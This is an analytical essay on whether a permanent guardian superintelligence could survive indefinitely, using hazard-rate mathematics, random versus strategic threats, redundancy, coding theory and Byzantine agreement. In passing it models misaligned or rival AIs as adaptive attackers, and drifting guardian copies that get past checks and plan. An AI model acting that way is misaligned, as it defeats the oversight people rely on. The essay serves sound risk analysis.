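# Adversarial threats and the long-run survival of a guardian superintelligence

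## Hazard rates and the idea of a permanent guardian AI

A guardian superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system, or an institution run by such systems, that permanently protects humanity from catastrophe. "Superintelligent" means far more capable than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Several writers on existential risk (the danger that humanity dies out or permanently destroys its prospects) base much of their hope for a long future on something like a guardian. They imagine an aligned AI (one that reliably pursues the goals people intended for it) protecting humanity from engineered plagues, wars and hostile AIs for millions of years or longer.

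Whether a guardian AI could last permanently depends partly on how its failure rate changes over time. Even a guardian with a very low failure rate will eventually fail unless that rate keeps falling fast enough.

### The case for falling risk, and the case for doubting it

"The discount rate is not zero", a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that humanity will always face some real yearly chance of destruction. In a September 2022 comment on the post, Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-run consequences of advanced AI, replied that the rate of extinction or similar catastrophe quite likely approaches zero within a few centuries, provided civilization survives that long. The forum's reference entry *time of perils* reprints his reasons. Some have little to do with AI, such as that rich societies can survive natural disasters and that settlements in space can outlast a collapse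 on one planet. The sixth describes a guardian AI: "Aligned AI blocks threats from misaligned AI (and many other things)." The seventh is that the same AI police could enforce a treaty against weapons of mass destruction for billions of years.

Shulman put the chance of reaching such a robust state at more than half, and thought that half would be plenty. Shulman suggested that the remaining risk in that state would be about one in a million per century, leaving aside exotic possibilities such as the shutdown of a simulation we live in. At that rate, civilization would last a million centuries, or 100 million years, on average. If the chance of reaching that state were only half, the average would still be 50 million years.

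The philosopher David Thorstad thinks that people assume this fall in risk too readily. The view that risk is high now but will soon drop to a low level and stay there is called the time of perils hypothesis, after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan. Thorstad (2022) points out in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* that those who think risk is high today usually blame new technology with unprecedented destructive power. Future technology will probably be more powerful still, so the same reasoning predicts that risk will rise. Anyone who expects it to fall needs to explain how humanity will learn to manage the new dangers. In the later version of the paper, *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad calls the hypothesis "a strong empirical assumption".

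Thorstad then tests the proposed explanations for why existential risk would fall. One is that humanity will grow wiser, for instance by becoming more united. But if a country with 5% of the world's people merged into a world state, it would have at most twenty times as many people to protect, and a twentyfold increase in concern for safety is far less than the hypothesis requires. Another is that humanity will settle other planets. This would help against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but the philosopher Toby Ord estimates the total risk from natural causes over the next century at one in ten thousand, compared with one in six from all causes. A third is that richer societies will spend more on safety. Thorstad replies that safety technology can itself be dangerous, because a machine that can push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push one towards it.

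Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) defend the third account in *Existential Risk and Growth*, agreeing that believers in the time of perils have mostly asserted it without much defence. In their economic model, safety is a luxury. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and the future they stand to lose matters more, so a sensible planner gives up more consumption for safety, and risk first rises and then falls. This result depends on the planner being sensible, and Thorstad doubts that real governments are.

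None of this is directly about a guardian AI. Thorstad mentions in a footnote the idea that AI might end the time of perils by putting civilization under a single entity able to manage the risks, but sets it aside as too large a subject for the paper. The idea still needs support, and a report by David Bernard for Rethink Priorities lists what that support would have to cover. The aligned AI must be capable enough to deal with the other existential risks. It must also hold off any misaligned AI that comes along later (here Bernard relies on the lock-in report by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman), stay aligned indefinitely, and never come under the control of bad actors. Finally, no unforeseen danger can strike before anyone has an answer to it. If each of these five premises has a 90% chance of being true and they are independent, their joint probability is 59%; at 50% each, it is 3%. The premises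 are surely not independent, because an AI good at the first job would probably be good at the second, so the joint probability should be higher for the same individual estimates. But staying aligned indefinitely is a very demanding condition, and assessing it requires a measure of risk that can change over time.

### Hazard rate and cumulative hazard

The hazard rate, written h(t), is the chance of failure per unit of time, given survival so far. A guardian's hazard in its thousandth century is the chance that it fails in that century if it is still standing when the century begins. The sum of the hazard rate from the start up to some time T is the cumulative hazard. The chance S(T) of surviving until T follows from it:

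$$S(T) = \exp\left(-\text{sum of the hazard up to } T\right) = e^{-\int_0^T h(t)\,dt}$$

Surviving a long period requires surviving every short interval within it, so the chances of surviving each interval multiply. When h is small, the chance of surviving one interval, 1 − h, is very close to e⁻ʰ. Multiplying powers of e adds their exponents, so the chance of surviving the whole period is approximately e raised to minus the cumulative hazard. A cumulative hazard of 0.01 leaves a 99% chance of survival, and a cumulative hazard of 1 leaves 37%. Cumulative hazard can grow without limit, so it is not a probability.

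The chance of reaching T depends only on the total risk accumulated by then, regardless of the order in which it arrives. The Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, which gives about a 90% chance of surviving a century. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, an essay critical of Thorstad, calculates that the same annual risk leaves less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years. The cumulative hazard over that period is 10. A constant risk a hundred thousand times smaller per century would also reach a cumulative hazard of 10 if it lasted long enough.

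### Three ways the hazard can behave

If Shulman's hazard of one in a million per century stays constant, the cumulative hazard over a billion years, or ten million centuries, is 10, and the chance of survival is about 0.005%. The decline follows the same law as radioactive decay, a comparison Ord draws for AI agents working through long tasks in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). An old atom is as likely to decay in the next hour as a new one. Similarly, a guardian with this constant hazard would have a half-life of about 69 million years, and surviving for 500 million years would not improve its prospects. *Modelling the longevity of complex living systems* (2024) finds the same memoryless pattern in the fossil record of even-toed hoofed mammals, whose chance of extinction did not fall with age.

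Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, calculates how low a constant risk per century would have to be for humanity to have even a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of lasting a billion years. The risk could be no more than about 1.8 in a million per century (Thorstad prints 1.6, a small error that doesn't affect the conclusion). That is roughly a hundred thousand times lower than the 15 to 20% that many pessimists assign to this century.

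If the hazard falls in inverse proportion to time, as k/t, where the constant k sets the starting level, then doubling the guardian's age halves its hazard. The cumulative hazard from time 1 to time T is k times the natural logarithm of T, and the chance of surviving that period is T⁻ᵏ. This chance tends to zero, but the decline can be very slow. With k = 0.1 and t counted in centuries, each tenfold increase in age reduces the remaining chance by about a fifth. The chance of survival is 20% after a billion years and falls to 1% after 10²⁰ centuries.

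When people say that something has stood the test of time, they have a hazard of this form in mind. Lindy's law holds that the expected remaining life of a technology or an idea grows in proportion to its present age. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a study of how long signs of alien technology might last, derives the power-law decline from that assumption. But if an institution can always expect to last as long again as it has already lasted, then k is 2, and it has only a one in a hundred chance of reaching ten times its present age.

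If the hazard falls faster still, as k/t², the total hazard from time 1 onwards never exceeds k. The chance of surviving forever therefore stays above zero, at e⁻ᵏ, which is about 90% when k = 0.1. Eubanks (2008) works through a version in yearly steps in *Survival Strategies*, where the total hazard over all years is about 1.64 times the first year's. A subject with a 90% chance of surviving the first year then has about an 84% chance of surviving forever.

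The table sets the three cases side by side, with t in centuries and the count starting at t = 1.

| Hazard per century | 1,000 years | 1 million years | 1 billion years | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, one in a million | 99.999% | 99% | 0.005% | 0 |
| 0.1/t | 79% | 40% | 20% | 0 |
| 0.1/t² | 91% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The guardian with the constant hazard starts out a hundred thousand times safer than the other two. It keeps its lead over the k/t guardian for about 140 million years and then loses it permanently. On very long timescales, the starting level of risk matters less than how quickly it falls.

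For survival without end to be possible, then, the hazard must fall fast enough for its sum to stay finite. It need not fall as fast as 1/t². Any power of t steeper than 1 will do, though a power only just above 1 piles up a great deal of risk before the sum levels off: with 1/t to the power 1.1, Eubanks's 84% becomes about a third. A hazard that shrinks by a fixed fraction each period does very well. If the risk this century is 20%, as the pessimists say, and the hazard halves every century from now on, the entire future is only as dangerous as two such centuries, and the chance of surviving for ever is 64%. (Over a merely enormous span, such as a billion years, a finite sum is more than one needs. A k/t hazard with k = 0.01 gives 85%.)

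A falling hazard therefore doesn't guarantee survival, as an example from Trammell and Aschenbrenner shows. Suppose that safety measures reduce the hazard in proportion to 1/t², while increasingly dangerous technology raises it in proportion to tᵏ. The net hazard is then proportional to tᵏ⁻². If k is 0.5, the total hazard over all time is finite and civilization may last forever. If k is 1.5, the total is infinite and catastrophe is certain, even though the hazard falls every century. People in either world would see the hazard falling, and would have trouble telling from their own records which world they were in.

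### Rust and burglars

Engineers can reduce a hazard by adding spare parts, since a system with enough spares fails only when all of them fail together. For stored data, Eubanks shows that adding one copy a year is enough to give a positive chance of lasting forever. The proof assumes that the copies fail independently, which Eubanks calls "a strong assumption". If there is any constant yearly chance, however small, of an event that destroys every copy at once, the chance of survival falls to zero in the long run.

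It is reasonable to assume that some threats are independent of what is being protected and how it is defended. A padlock on a garden shed rusts at a rate that depends on the metal and the weather, not on what is in the shed or whether the owner has bought a second padlock. If the climate stays the same, the rate at which padlocks rusted over the past ten years is a fair guide to the rate in the eleventh.

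Unlike rust, a burglar who picks locks can look at the padlock from the street, buy the same model, practise on it at home, and wait for a weekend when the owner is away. A second padlock of the same make will hardly delay someone who has learned to open the first. Ten years without a break-in may mean that the lock is good, that the shed held nothing worth stealing, or that the burglar was still practising. The burglar may also see a better lock and give up, so the owner's precautions can deter a burglar, though they can't deter rust.

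Shulman's list of dangers includes both random and strategic threats. Asteroids are a random threat because defences against them don't affect how often they arrive. A misaligned AI, or a state planning a war, is a strategic threat because it can observe the defence, plan around it and choose when to act. A guardian can hope to reduce the hazard from random threats quickly enough that its sum over time stays finite. It cannot simply assume that the hazard from strategic threats will fall as k/t², because the hazard in any century depends partly on what the guardian's opponents have learned from earlier ones. Whether the sum can still stay finite depends on how those opponents respond to each improvement in the defence, and on whether they ever run out of new methods of attack.

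## Which threats to a guardian are random and which are strategic

### Safety and security

Engineers distinguish safety, which is protection against accidents, from security, which is protection against attack. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) applies this distinction to AI, where safety covers software bugs, faulty specifications and misaligned goals, and security covers deliberate attempts to manipulate a system or steal from it. Methods from one field do not always carry over to the other. Menon and Vidalis note that safety engineers prioritize redundancy (spare copies) and diversity (copies built in different ways), and that this approach transfers poorly to cybersecurity.

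In practice, people use these terms inconsistently. Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet (2010), in *The SEMA referential framework*, compared definitions from power grids, nuclear power and telecommunications, and found that they conflicted and overlapped. A misaligned AI is also hard to classify. It counts as a safety problem under the 2025 definition, since nobody intended the misalignment. But once it exists and the guardian obstructs its plans, it will behave much as an attacker does, and its accidental origin doesn't help us predict how it will respond to a better defence.

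*Programming Satan's Computer* (1995), by the Cambridge computer scientists Ross Anderson and Roger Needham, gives the clearest account of the difference between random and strategic threats. It deals with cryptographic protocols, short exchanges of perhaps two to five messages in which computers prove who they are and agree on secret keys. People kept finding errors in well-known protocols years after publication, even though programs that short should be easy to get right. Anderson and Needham blamed the setting in which protocols run. Most programmers work on what the paper calls Murphy's computer, after the law that anything that can go wrong will. A protocol has to run on Satan's computer, a network that an opponent may control, whose answers can be "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment".

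One of their examples is a bank fraud. A large British bank wanted its cash machines to keep working while its mainframes were busy overnight, so it wrote each customer's encrypted PIN on the magnetic strip of the card. Nothing tied the PIN to the account number beside it. Without breaking the encryption, a criminal with a card-encoding machine changed the account number on their own card to somebody else's, typed their own PIN and withdrew the money. Random damage to the strip would almost never have produced a working card for a stranger's account, but the criminal could make one whenever they liked, and taught others how to do it.

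Such flaws can survive years of expert attention. Denning and Sacco published a protocol for distributing keys in 1982. It was weak from the start, but only in 1994 did Martín Abadi notice that anyone who received a message could use it to impersonate the sender. Another flaw, in a protocol that Needham himself had helped to design, took seventeen years to surface. It lets an attacker sit between two honest parties and relay their messages, much as a novice at postal chess can hold out against a grandmaster by playing two at once and copying each one's moves to the other. Anderson and Bond recall that an earlier weakness in Needham's work had started a debate about a choice that a guardian's designers also face: whether to guard against outsiders or insiders, and against the malicious or the merely careless.

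Even when a defense stops random and strategic failures equally well, the cause of a failure affects what happens next. A mechanical limiter that stops a centrifuge from spinning too fast works equally well whether the bad command came from a broken sensor or a saboteur. Sensors will go on breaking about as often as before, but a saboteur who learns about the limiter will look for another way to wreck the centrifuge.

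### Five tests

It is better to sort threats by how they behave than by intention, which is hard to observe and can mislead. Five questions are enough for most of the sorting.

*Does the rate change when the defence changes?* The hazard from a threat is the rate of attempts multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds, if we count an asteroid on a collision course as an attempt. Good defences lower the chance of success against hurricanes as well as terrorists, so a lower chance of success doesn't separate the two. Zhuang and Bier (2007), in *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters*, separate them by what else the risk depends on. In their model, the chance of damage from a natural disaster depends only on what the defender spends on protection. The chance of damage from an attack also depends on the attacker's effort, which the attacker can set after looking at the defence. With λ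 for the rate of attempts, p for the chance of success, d for the defence and a for the attacker's effort, the two hazards are:

$$h_{\text{random}} = \lambda \, p(d) \qquad\qquad h_{\text{strategic}} = \lambda(d)\, p(a(d),\, d)$$

A better defence against a random threat lowers the hazard, and the story ends there. Against an opponent it also changes the attacker's behaviour, and Zhuang and Bier find that the attacker may either ease off or try harder. (A guardian can lower λ for hardware faults too, by buying better chips. But the faults won't adjust to the new chips, so the guardian keeps the whole benefit.)

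Random faults strike parts according to how many there are and how fragile they are. Strategic attackers concentrate on the weakest part of a defence and move on as soon as someone patches it, as Li (2026) says of adversarial tasks in *Metis AI*. Anderson and Needham describe a prepayment electricity meter whose designers had protected the amount of money on each token but not the tariff code. People made tokens with a tariff of a fraction of a cent per kilowatt hour, which kept a meter running almost indefinitely, and stronger protection of the amount would not have stopped them.

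*Does it learn from failed attempts?* Spammers are a small-scale example of a threat that does. An ordinary statistical classifier is built on the assumption that the messages it filters do not depend on the classifier. Li cites research showing that performance drops quickly after deployment because spammers violate this assumption. Even on a hobbyists' forum with little at stake, Li expects spammers to get round each new method within weeks.

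Strategic threats differ from random ones in that they can choose when to strike. If a guardian's sensors are down for maintenance for one hour in every ten thousand, an asteroid has a one in ten thousand chance of first coming into view during that hour. An attacker who knows the schedule will strike during maintenance every time. Average reliability is therefore a good guide to the risk from asteroids but a very poor guide to the risk from such an attacker.

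A guardian may be able to deter or bargain with a strategic threat, but not a random one. Terrorists, unlike hurricanes, can be "informed, deceived, deterred, or distracted", as GIT Sicherheit's *Advances in Terrorism Risk Analysis* puts it. But deterrence may not work on every strategic actor. In *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions*, Sagan and Ostro (1994) recall that Hitler ordered the destruction of Germany when he faced defeat in 1945, and they doubt that the threat of nuclear retaliation would have stopped such a ruler from using nuclear weapons.

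For some threats, the answer is yes to only part of the list. When a drug kills most strains of a bacterium, the resistant ones multiply, and the disease evades the drug without any planning. A threat that changes under selection but without foresight is adaptive. It cannot save a useful mutation for a good moment, and no one can make a deal with it. It also tends to give more warning than an opponent who plans, because selection works on variants that are already spreading. Doctors can see resistance coming as more treatments fail, whereas a planner can rehearse in private and leave no record before the attack.

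### The threats compared

The table applies the tests to the main threats that a guardian might face.

| Threat | Rate responds to the defence? | Seeks the weakest point? | Learns from failure? | Chooses its moment? | Open to deterrence or bargaining? | What drives the rate, and whether the guardian can change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware faults | No | No | No | No | No | Heat, wear and radiation. Better parts and shielding lower the rate, and the gain lasts. |
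| Asteroids and supernovae | No | No | No | No | No | Orbits and the life cycles of stars. The guardian can deflect asteroids and spread out, but cannot stop a star from exploding. |
| Pathogens | Yes | By selection | By selection | No | No | Contact between hosts, mutation, and the drugs in use. The guardian can change much of this, though each drug favours resistant strains. |
| Drifting copies of the guardian | If its checks favour some variants | By selection | By selection | If a copy plans | If a copy plans | Copying errors, differing experience and gaps in supervision. Error correction and frequent resets can lower the rate a great deal. |
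| Human opponents | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually | Grievances, resources and the prospect of success. The guardian can change all three, for worse as well as for better. |
| Rival AIs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends on their goals | How many people can build one, and how well they control it. The guardian can restrict both building and access. |
| Alien civilisations | After contact | After contact | After contact | After contact | Unknown | How common they are and how far away. The guardian cannot change when they appear, only what they find. |

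The rows for drifting copies and aliens have conditional answers because those threats can change type. A copying error begins as an ordinary hardware fault and becomes a worse kind of threat only if the faulty copy gets past the guardian's checks and spreads, or starts to make plans. Chance determines when first contact with aliens happens, but not what follows.

*AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a report by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman on how long an AI-run institution could last, treats natural threats as a minor concern. Germs do not infect computers. Large asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions do most of their global damage by filling the sky with dust, and an AI civilisation running on nuclear power or stored energy could wait for the sky to clear. A guardian has a harder job because it must also keep people alive. It would need food stores and vaccines as well as reactors, although the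 report expects future technology to make pandemics much easier to contain.

*AGI and Lock-in* argues that an institution with uncontested power could use superior numbers and surveillance against human opponents and rival AIs, since it could run far more loyal AIs than there are people or disloyal AIs to watch. Even on this optimistic view, the main uncertainty about how much control would be enough to prevent worldwide destruction is cybersecurity, where the threat is an intelligent attacker. A world with centralised power might be open to a hack that would do less harm in a decentralised one.

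### Why "natural or man-made" is the wrong line

Ord's estimates, quoted earlier, use the more familiar division between natural and man-made risks. That division is useful for estimating risk from the past, because humanity has survived natural hazards for a very long time but has lived with nuclear weapons for less than a century. It is not much help in predicting how a threat will respond to a guardian, because a threat's origin doesn't determine whether it is random, adaptive or strategic. A failing memory chip is man-made but random. Drug-resistant bacteria adapt, and they can arise without anyone designing them. An alien fleet would be a strategic threat that no human had made.

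The line also hides the cases in which an agent makes use of a natural process.

### Asteroids that someone aims

Asteroids are the standard example of a random threat. Sagan and Ostro put the average interval between impacts that would disrupt civilisation at a few hundred thousand years, which gives odds of about 5,000 to 1 against one in the next century. Thorstad's warning about deflection technology goes back to the debate about asteroids, in which Sagan and Ostro also worked out what it would take to aim one at the Earth. About one of the roughly 100 large Earth-crossing asteroids then known would pass close enough each century for someone to divert it into the Earth. Diverting one of them, 1991 OA, during its approach in 2070 would take nuclear explosions totalling only about 60 megatons. If astronomers catalogued nearly all of the estimated 2,000 such objects, an attacker might need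 only a few years to find a suitable one and put it on a collision course.

A deflection system that stopped every natural impact would therefore make humanity safer only if the chance of misuse stayed below about 1 in 5,000 per century. Sagan and Ostro thought misuse was probably much more likely than that. They supported the survey but wanted to delay building deflectors until astronomers found an asteroid on a collision course, since there would probably be decades of warning.

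Astronomers have since found the great majority of the dangerous asteroids, and in 2022 NASA deflected one in a test. *Assessing the Risks of Dual-Use SSSB Deflection*, a reply to Sagan from the charitable organisation Founders Pledge, argues that the danger is smaller than it looks. ("SSSB" stands for small solar system body.) An attacker has to aim the asteroid at the Earth, while a defender only has to make it miss. The asteroid would take months or longer to arrive, which gives the defender time to deflect it. And anyone able to move asteroids could build cheaper and faster weapons.

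This reply is persuasive for the next century or so. It is less reassuring for a guardian that has to last millions of years, because Founders Pledge also concedes that settlers elsewhere in the solar system might have easier access to asteroids and less reason to spare the Earth. Unlike an estimate of the natural impact rate, an estimate of the risk from aimed asteroids requires Founders Pledge to ask what an attacker would want and what else the attacker could do.

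### Attacks that follow a disaster

An opponent can also wait for a natural disaster and strike while it lasts. Avraam, Ceferino and Dvorkin (2022), in *Operational and Economy-Wide Impacts of Compound Cyberattacks and Extreme Weather Events*, simulated this for New York State's electricity grid. In their model, the attacker picks which generators and power lines to disrupt, anticipating how the grid operator will reroute power to keep costs down. A heatwave that raised demand by 9% caused no shortage by itself. A cyberattack in normal weather left 4% of Long Island's demand unmet. When the attack came during the heatwave, 13% went unmet and almost 600,000 customers were affected.

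The attacker in this scenario knows the whole network and times the attack perfectly, so 13% is closer to a worst case than a forecast. But a guardian that studied heatwaves and cyberattacks separately and added up the damage would have prepared for 4%.

Some evidence suggests that terrorist attacks cluster after natural disasters. Using data on 167 countries from 1970 to 2007, Berrebi and Ostwald's *Earthquakes, Hurricanes, and Terrorism* (2011) found that 25,000 additional deaths from natural disasters were associated with about 22% more terrorist attacks in the following year and 33% more deaths from terrorism. Their *Exploiting the Chaos* (2013) found increases in both domestic and transnational terrorism. An increase within a year doesn't prove that anyone timed an attack to follow a disaster, since disasters can also weaken governments or create new grievances. But under any of these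 explanations, the rates of disasters and attacks are linked. Zhuang and Bier treat damage from the two as independent, which simplifies the mathematics but is too optimistic here.

An attacker can also use a natural disaster as cover. *Outer Space Cyberattacks* (2024) points out that solar radiation can flip bits in a satellite's computer and crash it, much as a cyberattack could, so an attacker might wait for a solar storm to avoid suspicion. A guardian that recorded the loss as a random fault would underestimate its opponents. An attacker could also target the systems that track natural hazards or protect against them, then let a hazard cause the damage.

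### Accidents that many actors could cause

Some accidents happen at random, but their rate depends on how many people could cause one. Sagan and Ostro worried about incompetent or inattentive technicians as well as tyrants, and thought it unrealistic to hope that many nations with deflection technology would keep each other in check. Each additional nation with the technology could also make a mistake.

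If n independent actors each have a chance p of causing a catastrophe in a given century, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

$$1-(1-p)^n \approx np \quad \text{when } np \text{ is small.}$$

If p is one in a million, a single actor poses the same risk per century that Shulman's robust civilisation faces. A hundred thousand such actors bring the risk to nearly 10% per century, even if each is just as careful. If the number of capable actors started at one and doubled every century, it would pass a hundred thousand after 17 centuries. The same reasoning is behind worries about experiments or machines that could endanger a whole galaxy once many settlements can run or build them.

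Accidents of this sort are random, because nobody aims them at weak points, times them or adapts them after a failure. Yet the guardian has more control over their rate than over the rate of supernovae, because it can limit how many actors have the dangerous technology. If only three licensed laboratories may run a risky experiment, there will be fewer accidents, but everyone else who wants the results will have a reason to run it in secret.

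## What redundancy does against random faults and against an opponent

Suppose a guardian runs as five copies on separate computers and does only what at least three of them decide. Each copy has a 0.001 chance of failing in any given year, the copies fail independently, and engineers replace the broken ones at the end of the year. The guardian goes wrong only if three or more copies fail in the same year. There are ten ways to choose three copies out of five, so the chance of that is about

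$$10 \times 0.001^3 = 10^{-8}$$

That is one in a million per century, the same remaining risk that Shulman suggested for a robust civilisation. A single copy would have a nearly 10% risk per century. Each further pair of copies divides the risk by almost 300, so a guardian can reach nearly any level of safety against independent faults with a modest amount of hardware.

Suppose the copies also share a flaw, a common vulnerability, and each year there is a 0.001 chance that someone exploits it. If that happens, all the copies fail together and the vote doesn't help. The total yearly risk is the risk from the common vulnerability plus the risk that enough copies fail by coincidence. The table gives this total for common vulnerabilities with yearly risks of 0.001 and 0.000001.

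| Copies | Independent faults only | With a common risk of 0.001 | With a common risk of 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.001003 | 4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 5 | 1 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.00100001 | 1.01 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 7 | 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.001 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |

Adding copies cannot reduce the risk of a failure that they all share. If that risk is 0.001 a year, the guardian has a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years, whether it has five copies or five million. Even the rarer flaw makes the risk for five copies about a hundred times what it would be if they failed independently.

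An opponent would deliberately look for a vulnerability that redundant parts share, but natural causes sometimes expose one too. For example, an aircraft with a triply redundant system once crashed because a single mode of vibration affected all three parts.

Even if there is no such flaw and the opponent has to break into each copy separately, extra copies help much less than they do against random faults. Random faults have to coincide by luck, so the risk falls exponentially as the number of copies grows, but an opponent can make the failures coincide. If each break-in takes a month of work, defeating a majority of five copies takes three months, and a majority of seven takes four.

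### Storing a message when someone chooses the errors

Coding theory gives a precise measure of how much more redundancy is needed against an opponent than against random faults. A guardian that stores its goals for centuries has to protect them from flipped bits. An error-correcting code does this by spreading a message over more bits than it would otherwise need. The rate of a code is the share of stored bits that carry the message. At a rate of 0.5, a million-bit message takes up two million bits.

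Alrabiah and Guruswami (2026), in *Binary code rate bounds via classical-quantum channels*, trace the theory back to two models of error. In Claude Shannon's model, noise flips each bit at random with probability p. In Richard Hamming's, the code must recover the message from every pattern of up to a given number of flips, wherever they fall, which amounts to protection against an opponent who chooses the worst pattern. For random flips, the best possible rate is exactly

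$$1 - h(p), \qquad h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

With 10% of the bits flipped, this comes to about 0.53.

When an opponent can flip any 10% of the bits, the codewords (the bit strings the code uses) must differ from one another in more than 20% of their positions. If two differed in exactly 20%, the opponent could change one until it was halfway to the other, and nobody could tell which one the guardian had stored. Random flips scatter over the whole string and hardly ever move it towards another codeword, so a code for random errors can pack its codewords much more closely.

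The best known codes with a worst-case guarantee have a rate of 1 − h(0.2), or about 0.28. This rate, given by the Gilbert–Varshamov bound from the 1950s, is still the best known for long binary codes, according to Yuan and Zhu (2026) in *A Θ(n)-Multiplicative Improvement of the Gilbert-Varshamov Bound for Linear and Quantum Codes*. Their improvement multiplies the number of possible messages by a factor proportional to the length of the code, which adds only about twenty bits of message to a code a million bits long.

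Better codes may exist, but they cannot reach 0.53. An upper bound from 1977 limits the rate for this guarantee to about 0.461. It stood until 2026, when several results, including one by an internal OpenAI model, lowered it slightly. *The Honeycomb Framework for Code Bounds* (Gay, Jeronimo and Liu, 2026) puts it at about 0.459. An opponent who picks the errors therefore reduces the rate by at least an eighth, and by nearly half with the best codes known. With those codes, a million-bit message needs about 3.6 million bits of storage against chosen flips, compared with about 1.9 million against random ones.

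The two models also differ in how many errors a code can tolerate. With random errors, some fraction of the bits can carry the message as long as the chance of a flip is below one half, but with worst-case errors that fraction falls to zero once the opponent can flip a quarter of the bits. To survive that many flips, codewords would have to differ from each other in more than half their positions, which is impossible for a large set of strings. Pairs of strings differ most often in a given position when half the strings have a 0 there and half have a 1, and even then only about half the pairs differ.

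The limit of a quarter applies when the decoder has to return a single answer. If it can return a short list that includes the right answer, a code can achieve the rate of 1 − h(p) even against a worst-case opponent, but something outside the code then has to choose from the list.

Hiding the codeword from the opponent also works. *Explicit Capacity-achieving Codes for Worst-Case Additive Errors* (Guruswami, 2009) considers an opponent who may know the message but must choose which bits to flip without seeing the codeword. If the sender mixes a small number of random bits into the encoding, the full rate for random errors is available again, and the receiver doesn't need to know the random bits. Much of the opponent's advantage in Hamming's model therefore comes from seeing what the guardian has stored.

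### Agreeing when some of the copies lie

If f of a guardian's 2f + 1 copies give a wrong answer, the other f + 1 can outvote them, provided a reliable vote counter sees all the answers. But the counter is then a single point of failure that an opponent can attack. Without a counter, the copies have to agree by exchanging messages, and a copy under an opponent's control can send different messages to different copies.

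Lamport, Shostak and Pease named this problem in 1982 in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, which describes generals who surround a city and must agree on a plan by messenger, although some of them are traitors. They proved that if messages are unsigned, reaching agreement when f machines send false messages takes at least 3f + 1 machines in total.

A commander has two lieutenants, and one of the three may be a traitor. The commander orders Lieutenant 1 to attack, but Lieutenant 2 reports that the commander said "retreat". Either Lieutenant 2 is lying about a loyal commander, or the commander is a traitor who gave each lieutenant a different order. Lieutenant 1 receives the same messages in both cases, and since a loyal lieutenant must obey a loyal commander, Lieutenant 1 has to attack in both. By the same reasoning, a loyal Lieutenant 2 who was ordered to retreat has to retreat. If the commander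 is the traitor, the two loyal lieutenants therefore do opposite things.

A third lieutenant solves the problem. Each lieutenant tells the other two what the commander said, then follows the majority of the three versions. If one lieutenant lies about a loyal commander, each of the others still has two true versions and one false one. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and pass on what they heard, so they all have the same three versions and make the same choice, though it may not be a good one.

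The result for larger groups follows from the case of three. If some method let 3f machines cope with f liars, three generals could each simulate f machines and use the method to cope with one traitor, which is impossible.

Outvoting ten wrong copies takes 21 machines in all, and reaching agreement when ten copies send false messages takes 31. The extra ten are needed because a copy can't see which messages the others sent each other. In larger systems, the share of bad copies that the guardian can tolerate is just under a half for outvoting and just under a third for agreement.

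Ordinary breakdowns can also give different parts of a system conflicting information. Lamport and colleagues point out that a faulty sensor may put a weak signal on a wire, which some processors read as a 0 and others as a 1. Very reliable systems therefore need some protection against such faults even if they have no enemies.

Signatures remove most of the need for extra copies. If every general signs each message and nobody can forge a signature, a lieutenant cannot misreport an order, and a commander who signs two conflicting orders exposes himself as a traitor. Loyal generals can then agree however many traitors there are. How strong the signature must be depends on the threat. Against random malfunctions, it is enough to multiply each message by a secret number and keep the remainder after dividing by some large power of two, because a broken machine could produce the right result only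 by chance. Against what Lamport and colleagues call "malicious intelligence", the signature has to withstand someone trying to work out the secret, which is a problem in cryptography. If all the copies rely on the same signature scheme, anyone who breaks it has found a vulnerability they all share.

Both codes and voting can withstand an opponent who can corrupt only a limited share of the parts, provided the guardian adds some extra storage and machines. A superintelligence could easily supply these. Ensuring that the opponent can corrupt only a limited share is harder.

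### Programs that fail together

Five copies of the same program share all its bugs. An old remedy is N-version programming, in which separate teams each write a program from the same specification and the programs vote. In the 1980s, the Airbus A310 used two versions to control its slats and flaps. The Swedish railways used two for signalling around Gothenburg and turned the lights red if the two programs' outputs differed.

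The method relies on independently written programs failing independently. Knight and Leveson published a test of this assumption in 1986, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities, told not to discuss the work with each other, wrote 27 programs for a simplified missile defence system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 trial cases, and then all 27 ran on the same million randomly generated cases.

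Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million cases. Independent failures at the same individual rates would have produced only about 126 such cases. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found occurred in more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which works in exact mathematics but goes wrong when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two ways, depending on which is in the middle. The programmers made these mistakes independently, because the problem was difficult. Experience did not prevent them either, as the program by the most experienced real-time programmer in the group shared several faults with other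 programs.

Redundancy still helped. Averaged over the 27 programs, a single version failed on about 700 cases in a million. The published counts imply that a randomly chosen trio would have lost its correct majority on about 37, which is 19 times better. If failures had been independent, as the standard calculation assumes, the figure would have been about one in a million, so the trio's implied failure rate was more than thirty times higher than that calculation predicts.

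Knight and Leveson acknowledge that their experiment covered a single problem, that the programs were at most about a thousand lines long, and that most of the students had little professional experience. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and the two replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of the critics had misdescribed it. They concluded only that the method can be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it is useless.

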